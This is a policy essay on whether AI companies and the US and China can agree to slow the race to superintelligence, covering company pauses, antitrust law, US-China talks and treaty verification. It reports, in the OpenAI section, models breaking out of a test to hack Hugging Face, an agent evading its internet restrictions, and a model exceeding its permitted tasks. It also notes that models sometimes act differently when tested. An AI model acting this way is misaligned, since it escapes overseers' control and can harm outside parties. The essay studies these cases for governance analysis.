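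In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt. They reason that an AI powerful enough to give a country a decisive military advantage would also be powerful enough to escape its control or provoke a war. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Root (2026), also finds that mounting risks to everyone could create conditions for cooperation. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* challenges the popular argument that a careful company or country must build AGI because others will build it anyway.

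To produce a stag hunt, the danger to the winner must outweigh what a player gains by moving first. It isn't enough that the winner suffers from a catastrophe, which is true in both columns of the table and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Companies may also judge the danger differently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. A company that believes this about its own work has less reason to fear its own speed than the speed of its rivals.

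In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Roger Dearnaley put numbers on this view. If a company thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if it races, and only 60 per cent if somebody else does, stopping alone looks unwise. But several companies can each believe they are the careful one, and then none of them stops.

Profit from ordinary sales can also give a company good reason to race to AGI, even if it fears the result. Suppose c is 40 but AGI has only a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, so the players can expect nine years of business before the year it arrives. Keeping a normal pace is worth 16 more than accelerating alone (60 − 44). If accelerating alone brings more than about 1.8 in extra profit each year, nine years of that profit outweigh the 16, and the players are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

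### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed the group's letter, but no company paused. Unlike the biologists before Asilomar, AI companies don't need their peers' approval to profit from their work.

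Anthropic had made a stricter promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in a new version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This makes some sense in the race model, where a leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead. But it also makes the promise weakest when the race is closest, which is when the leader in the model takes the greatest risks. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

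In a June essay on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic's research institute said the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one company would change who was in front without giving the world a way to decide what to do next. It also listed what a credible agreement would need, including rules for when a pause starts and ends and someone to apply them.

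The newsletter Tech Trenches dismissed the offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse. In a stag hunt, though, it is reasonable to wait for assurance that others will cooperate, and publicly offering to join them may encourage them to do so. Anthropic gave up nothing in the meantime by making the offer.

Anthropic gave up more by holding back Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held it back from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. He is the only source for the size of that loss. Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

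In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement does not ask any company to slow down yet, and the signatories' employers gave up little. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted companies to start designing the means of slowing down without waiting for the government.

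### OpenAI's pauses and danger thresholds

OpenAI slowed down after some of its unreleased models broke out of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August.

On 20 September an AI agent that OpenAI was training got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and operation in which its most capable models could use tools, until it was confident of its safeguards. Two days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permitted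 tasks during internal tests.

These pauses probably slowed OpenAI's progress. Dearnaley estimated that the company's safety problems that autumn delayed it by about six weeks. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Another attack by its agents could have brought lawsuits and stricter laws, and many customers would have hesitated to buy a model that went beyond its instructions. Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 Astra was not on sale, but they had to rely on OpenAI to tell them what it was training.

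OpenAI has also published thresholds that are supposed to determine when it holds back. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model whose dangerous capabilities reach the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

On 1 September OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. It began releasing the model two days later but limited the most dangerous abilities to a small group of testers. In August it had also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. The threshold changed how OpenAI developed and sold the model, but it did not prevent the release. The 2025 version of the framework also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. Like Anthropic's revised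 policy, this gave the least cautious competitor some influence over everyone else.

### Amodei's September proposal

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies let in independent evaluators, that democratic governments and companies together govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day.

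Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, badges, company laptops and access like an employee's. Amodei also hoped for joint limits on the pace of progress, and argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. The companies' leaders endorsed this idea but did not promise to slow by any particular amount.

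Giving evaluators access could help with the problem of trust, but it exposes trade secrets, just as weapons inspections can expose military secrets. Zvi Mowshowitz, who welcomed the commitment, wrote on his blog, thezvi, that the companies had not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

In a first test, researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that around 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from the company's own use of AI. This was a better check than the company's word, but according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before the report was published.

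### What antitrust law lets competitors agree

On 18 September four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They also asked to represent other subscribers across the country.

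The plaintiffs cited the September endorsements and the employees' July statement. According to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, they accepted that each company may slow down on its own for safety and objected only to a collective slowdown. They also did not object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

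The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. For most agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. But when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering its justification. A joint pause by AI companies looks much like such an agreement, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

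Felstead's two papers suggest roughly this scale of risk.

| What the companies do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone whether to slow down | Low, because they have no agreement |
| They obey a law that requires them to stop at a certain threshold | Low |
| They share safety methods or test each other's models | Depends on whether they also exchange commercially sensitive information |
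| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
| They agree with one another to pause | High |

The auditor's role comes from a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop work on it, and other developers would stop work on similar models until somebody had dealt with the danger. Even with separate contracts, one company's failed test would reduce the output of the others, so a court might still treat the arrangement as a restraint of trade.

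Safety may be a weak defence in an antitrust case. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead acknowledges that a court might treat AI differently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not customers. But a company that lost could owe three times the damages, and the fear of years in court may be enough to deter an agreement that a judge would eventually allow.

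The 2020 clearance for makers of COVID-19 antibodies would be an awkward precedent for an agreement to slow AI development, because those companies wanted to share information to produce more. Officials can still make other kinds of cooperation legally safer. In 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several commenters asked them to protect joint safety work.

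Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law before acting. The Trump administration rejected the idea, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, and the president called the danger of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

The plaintiffs may have trouble proving that public praise for an essay was an agreement, since no company said how much it would slow down. That vagueness also makes the endorsements nearly useless for reassuring rivals. Rivals could trust a pause only if it came with definite commitments, inspections and consequences for cheating, but each of these would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had agreed to restrict output.

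### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and has no legal force. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the maker of Grok. On 3 December their representatives met officials and set dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
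|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will introduce controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

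Because the companies are taking these steps together, none has to fear bearing the expense alone. None of the steps limits how quickly a company may train or release a model, so they should raise fewer antitrust problems than a joint pause. Outsiders will soon be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor, but they will find it harder to judge the auditor's work, since the company will be paying for it, as Ethyl paid for much of the research on leaded petrol. No penalty has been announced for missing the dates.

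### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and usually the largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the work was not good enough by January.

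He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it if the model's release were delayed by the full six weeks. The release might be delayed by less, because Anthropic could meanwhile use its computers and researchers to improve models it had already pretrained. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Anthropic also adopted a rule that, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make later models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the rule as an experiment.

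The rule probably slows research only a little. If a new model would speed up research by 10 per cent, researchers who carry on with the old model for the 14 days lose about 1.4 days of progress. If the new model would speed them up by 50 per cent, they lose seven days. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, which would mean 6 to 9 days of lost progress in the first case and 30 to 45 in the second. As AI does more of the research, each day of waiting will mean more lost progress and matter more for safety.

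Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see the work begin. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had simply reached a natural break between models.

Other readers replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake delay, and that Anthropic would not risk its reputation for so small a gain. One of them made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence. A company would have the least reason to fear losing trust at that point, like a player near the known end of a repeated game.

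Anthropic had already told investors, in the share-sale prospectus it filed publicly on 26 October, that it was delaying the pretraining of a new model by more than a month to protect its weights. Tech Trenches accuses it of presenting the delay to investors as a risk and to the public as leadership. But the earlier disclosure also makes the delay more believable, because a company can face legal consequences for a false statement in a prospectus. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something.

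Anthropic's shares had started trading on 19 November after a sale that raised $81 billion. On the day of Amodei's announcement they rose by 15.9 per cent, according to WPXI. The rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to seriously harm the company, though it doesn't show that they rewarded the delay, because funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day.

### How much the companies gave up

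All of these decisions were deliberate, so the companies knew broadly what they were giving up. The table covers the other four questions and also shows who can check.

| | Gain given up | Could a rival take it? | Who benefits? | Compelled or paid? | Who can check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | Months of sales and part of a lead | Yes | Largely others | No | Customers, for the missing sales; nobody outside, for the lead |
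| Employees' statement | Almost nothing | No | Others, if governments act | No | Anyone |
| OpenAI pauses training | Weeks of progress | Yes | OpenAI and others | Partly, by its own incidents | Mainly OpenAI's staff |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of a flawed model | Yes | OpenAI, its customers and others | Partly, by the model's flaws | Anyone can see that it is not on sale |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | Sales of Astra's full cyber abilities | Yes | Largely others | No | Customers, in part |
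| Companies admit evaluators | Some secrecy | Partly | Largely others, later | No | The evaluators |
| White House accord | The cost of controls and auditors | Very little | The companies and others | Political pressure | Auditors, whom the companies pay |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks, perhaps less in practice | Yes | Anthropic and others | No | Mainly Anthropic's staff |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Probably a few days for each new model | Yes | Largely others, later | No | Mainly Anthropic's staff |

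Holding back Mythos comes closest to giving up a competitive advantage for a long-term benefit. The delay of pretraining comes next, but better security also benefits Anthropic by protecting its most valuable property from theft.

Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory of how a company can improve its industry implies that a company recovers some of what it gives up through restraint. Many people, he writes, join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down about it, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, some of Anthropic's restraint is less of a sacrifice than it looks because it helps with recruitment, but rivals are also more likely to copy it. Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits cite the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also points out that Anthropic tries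 to lead the industry in capability as well as safety, which pushes everyone to go faster.

### Who would gain from compulsory rules

Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and limits on recursive self-improvement. He also wants it to block models that pass certain danger thresholds without matching safeguards. Such a law would bind his competitors and remove most of the antitrust problem.

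Critics see a risk of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily afford evaluators and long waits, while a smaller laboratory trying to catch up would face the same costs with far less money. It also cites a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which reached the press in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules.

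After the draft became public, an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise the language on state rules. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. He also wants the law to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most small companies.

The fixed cost of testing would still be harder on a small company that reached the frontier. Under a waiting period, however, the company with the best model gives up the most by not using it. DuPont also stood to gain from limits on CFCs, and those limits still protected the ozone layer. Anthropic's stake in regulation is a reason to examine each clause of a bill closely, but it doesn't show that the bill would harm the public.

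## Governments and the prospect of an agreement on the pace of AI

A law of the kind Amodei wants would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. How much that matters depends partly on how far ahead the American companies are. In September 2026 President Trump claimed that the US led China by at least a year, but a manager at Alibaba Cloud put Chinese models only "100 days behind" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*).

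If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese companies carried on as before, a one-year lead would last two years and a 100-day lead only 200 days. If both halved their speed, the Chinese companies would not get any closer. The US government therefore has much less to fear from slowing its industry if China does the same.

### What the United States and China have agreed so far

The US and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where China also objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). Two years later the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in Beijing that the two countries would work out a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors".

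On 20 September 2026 Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports. President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week. The two countries then established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet in which the White House promised the next exchange by November.

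The fact sheet did not define an incident. It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). For example, it was not clear whether July's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would have qualified.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

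Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific countries. They promised an "action plan" for their countries' overall relationship, and the Chinese account mentioned greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The next day, back in Washington, he said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for Trump, but he did not explain what the guardrails would be.

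The status of the dialogue and the channel was unclear in early December, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting about them in Shenzhen.

### Why warnings are easier to agree on than limits

A government that warns a rival about a dangerous AI system gives up a little secrecy and can hope for a warning in return. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other of accidents with nuclear weapons. Neither agreement removed any missiles. The two countries agreed to limit missiles only after satellites allowed each to check the other's compliance.

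A government may still withhold a warning, because reporting an incident shows a rival what its systems can do and how they failed. The Soviet government said nothing in public about the Chernobyl accident for more than two days, until after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. A channel is also useless if the other side doesn't answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

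Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that the two countries should agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. That would make the channel more useful, but it would not slow AI development. Sharing tests would be a somewhat larger sacrifice, because a good test for dangerous abilities also shows how to draw them out of a model. Only a limit on capability would require either country to give up a large military or commercial gain.

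### Why neither government wants to slow down

Trump objects that the United States would be giving up its lead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after the September summit he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that others wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead. Before the summit, he had said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the US-China dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

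In May, Bessent said the United States and China could discuss AI only because the United States was ahead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). The leading country can negotiate from a stronger position, but it also has the most to lose from an agreement that lets the other side catch up.

China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by condemning "fear-mongering", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that an editorial in the state-backed *Global Times* accused him of trying to hold back Chinese AI. China has some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei wants to keep American export controls in place during any slowdown. On 16 November, two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened those controls. CNA's *Warm embrace,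 fragile truce* explains that the new rule was meant to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres.

Chinese leaders have nevertheless been more willing than Trump to acknowledge the danger. In June Premier Li Qiang warned of "losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

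Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told the Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount". But he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. These restrictions partly overlap with Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement, so a rule limited to such systems may be easier to negotiate than a general slowdown.

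The United States could also offer China access to advanced chips, which China wants, in exchange for restraint. But the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls were not on the agenda in the AI talks. Export controls give China no reason to hold back if they stay in place whatever China does. Selling the chips would speed up Chinese AI, however, so the United States would need a way to check how China used them.

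### Treaties that take effect only when AI becomes dangerous

One way around both governments' reluctance is to agree now on a pause that would begin later. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional treaty of this kind in 2025. Developers would face close oversight once training a model took more than an agreed number of calculations. Government AI safety institutes would audit the model and the developer's security and management, and could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable.

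Governments would give up little by signing an agreement, because most of the sacrifice would come only if a model turned out to be dangerous. Complying would be harder, because the leading country would probably reach the limit first and have to stop while its rival caught up. It would therefore have a strong reason to dispute any finding that its model was dangerous.

Capability is also hard to measure. An evaluator might test whether a model can break into a well-defended network or carry out AI research without help. A developer that wants its model to pass can test half-heartedly, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. A model that passes may become dangerous later if somebody gives it better tools. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned in Hong Kong that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. A model that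 fails a test already exists, so somebody could steal it.

The experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg suggest a further problem, because their students cooperated only when they knew where the danger began. A treaty can set a precise test score as the limit, but governments still won't know where the danger begins. A government that believes it begins far above the agreed limit will be tempted to go past that limit.

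### Limits on large training runs

Compute is easier to measure than capability, so many proposals limit the size of training runs. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 of 2022 achieves in practice, and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. To finish training in 90 days, a developer then needs the following equipment.

| Calculations in the training run | Chips needed | Power needed |
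|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

By 2025, training the largest models took more than 10²⁶ operations. A data centre for a training run of that size needs as much power as tens of thousands of homes, so satellites and electricity records would probably reveal it. But the equipment for a run of 10²⁴ operations fits into about ten racks in an ordinary building.

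The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations. That limit is well below the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so the treaty would do much more than slow AI development. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would also have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

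In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors could check whether developers were obeying a limit on training. Governments would track chips from the factory, so that nobody could collect a large number in secret. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that the records matched the training it had declared.

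Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 32,000 of them for a banned run. Inspectors who examine 100 chips at random have a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 32,000. If the banned run needs only 320 chips, the chance falls to 3 per cent, and the inspectors would have to examine about 10,000 chips to restore it to 96 per cent.

Inspectors could in principle confirm that a training run was legal without learning how the model worked, which would avoid much of the conflict between inspection and secrecy. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere outlined six largely independent ways to verify compliance with AI rules, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and protection for whistleblowers. Several of these still need substantial research, and the owner of a chip has plenty of time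 to tamper with it.

Each side might also suspect the other of using the monitoring equipment to spy. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in a chip it sold there. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

### How countries could get around a training limit

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 32,000 chips to train today will take 4,000 of the same chips in two years. If AI doubled the speed of this research, the model would take only 500 chips. Governments could lower the limit to keep up, but each reduction would make violations easier to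 hide. The institute's draft treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. Such research can look like ordinary computer science, so inspectors would face a similar difficulty to the one they face with biological weapons.

Hidden chips are another weakness. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That many chips would be enough for four simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. A complete register would have to show who was using each chip, because a company can rent computing power in another country. A developer could also split a run between several smaller sites.

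A country that obeys the limit can still gain by stealing a model that someone else trained before the treaty or in breach of it. American companies and officials already accuse Chinese firms of training their models on the output of American ones, which China denies. Better security at AI companies would therefore help a treaty as well as the companies. Without better security, a leader that paused might have its best model stolen by a rival that had not.

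A limit on training also does little to stop AI systems from doing AI research, because the systems doing that work have already been trained. A company could run thousands of copies of a permitted model to design its successor. Inspectors would need to know what the copies were working on to control this, which would reveal far more of a company's secrets than a count of its calculations. Faster research would also give inspectors less time to detect cheating. In Coe and Vaynman's model, cheating that is more likely to succeed quickly can be deterred only by a higher chance of detection.

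### Rules for leaving and for ending a pause

A treaty on the pace of AI would have to let countries leave, because few governments would sign it otherwise. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice to withdraw. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. When it left in 2003, it claimed it needed to wait only one more day, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

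A notice period helps only if it gives the other parties time to respond. If a training run takes 90 days, six months' notice would let the others start their own runs before the departing country finished, unless it had started early. But if a pause on training lasted two years and a country doubled its number of chips each year, it could then complete the same run in about 23 days. A treaty that stopped training but let countries keep building data centres would become easier to escape each year. Limiting data centres too would be expensive, because the same chips serve ordinary customers.

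The end of the pause is just as hard to design. If everyone knows the end date, the parties have less reason to comply as it approaches, as in a repeated game with a known last round. If the pause lasts until evaluators agree that AI is safe, a country that is behind can prolong it by refusing to agree. The biologists of 1974 avoided much of this problem by planning a conference to replace their moratorium with safety rules. AI researchers don't yet agree on what rules would make superintelligence safe.

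### Is AI like nuclear weapons?

In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The IAEA checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Supporters of the analogy hope that inspectors could track AI chips in a similar way.

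Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, replied that AI and nuclear technology have little in common. The effects of a nuclear explosion are well known, but experts still dispute whether AI could cause a catastrophe on that scale. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes very little, while the number of chips needed for a given model falls quickly.

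Baker was more hopeful in a 2023 study of nuclear verification. He argued that the problems of checking AI treaties could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors had managed, but only if governments prepared early. They would need secure ways to inspect chips and a partial inspection system they could expand once they had the political will.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang drew a different lesson from nuclear history, arguing that states could deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rivals' projects. This would not require a treaty, but each state would still have to find its rivals' most dangerous projects. Sabotage could also start a war, especially if states had not agreed beforehand which projects were unacceptable.

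In 2024, Michael Vermeer of RAND compared four earlier technologies: nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. AI shares some features with each. He concluded that the best model for governing AI depends on how serious its risks are and how much equipment it takes to build.

| Feature of frontier AI | Similar technology | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Training the largest models takes scarce equipment | Nuclear technology | AI chips have many more lawful uses |
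| Anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it | Encryption | Running a large model for many users takes many chips |
| Useful and dangerous research look alike | Genetic engineering | AI companies would lose far more income by pausing |
| Private companies do most of the work | The internet | Governments see AI as a source of military power |

The United States tried to control information as if it were equipment when it classified strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. But after the programmer Phil Zimmermann released his PGP software in 1991, it quickly spread abroad, and MIT Press published the code as a book. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years without charging him, and had relaxed most of the controls by 2000.

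The nuclear analogy is therefore most useful for training, which takes many chips, and least useful once someone has released or stolen a model. It also becomes less useful as training gets cheaper.

### How likely is an agreement to limit AI?

The best argument that an agreement is feasible starts with the number of participants it would need, which is far smaller than for the ozone treaty. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Perhaps a dozen companies can train a frontier model, nearly all of them in the United States or China. Like the battleships of 1922, large data centres also take many months to build and are hard to hide.

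The two countries also share the danger. If it is large enough, the race is a stag hunt, in which each side does best to hold back as long as the other does. Inspections could then give each government enough confidence in the other's restraint to keep to the agreement without acting against its own interest.

Sceptics can accept all of this and still expect governments to refuse an agreement. A limit on AI could affect a country's whole economy, its intelligence services and most of its weapons, so AI has no obvious substitute, unlike the INF missiles. If the lead is narrow, even a brief undetected violation could change which country is ahead.

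The strongest objection is that the governments disagree about the danger. Trump dismisses the risk of an AI takeover, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly enough for societies to adapt. A government that thinks the danger is small faces a prisoner's dilemma, so it would need a side payment or the threat of a penalty, as well as inspections, to comply with an agreement.

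Politics strengthens the sceptics' case for now. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, and a later president could leave it, as Trump left the Paris Agreement. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which the economist Guo Shan told CNA had reduced Trump's ability to keep his promises. She also thinks a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China has made talks on AI safety less likely, because Chinese officials don't know whom to deal with in a divided administration.

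A binding limit therefore looks unlikely under the present governments unless an accident changes their view of the danger. Following Baker's advice to prepare early would require a much smaller sacrifice, since the two countries could test ways of inspecting a few data centres without slowing AI development. The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would not let either country count the other's chips.
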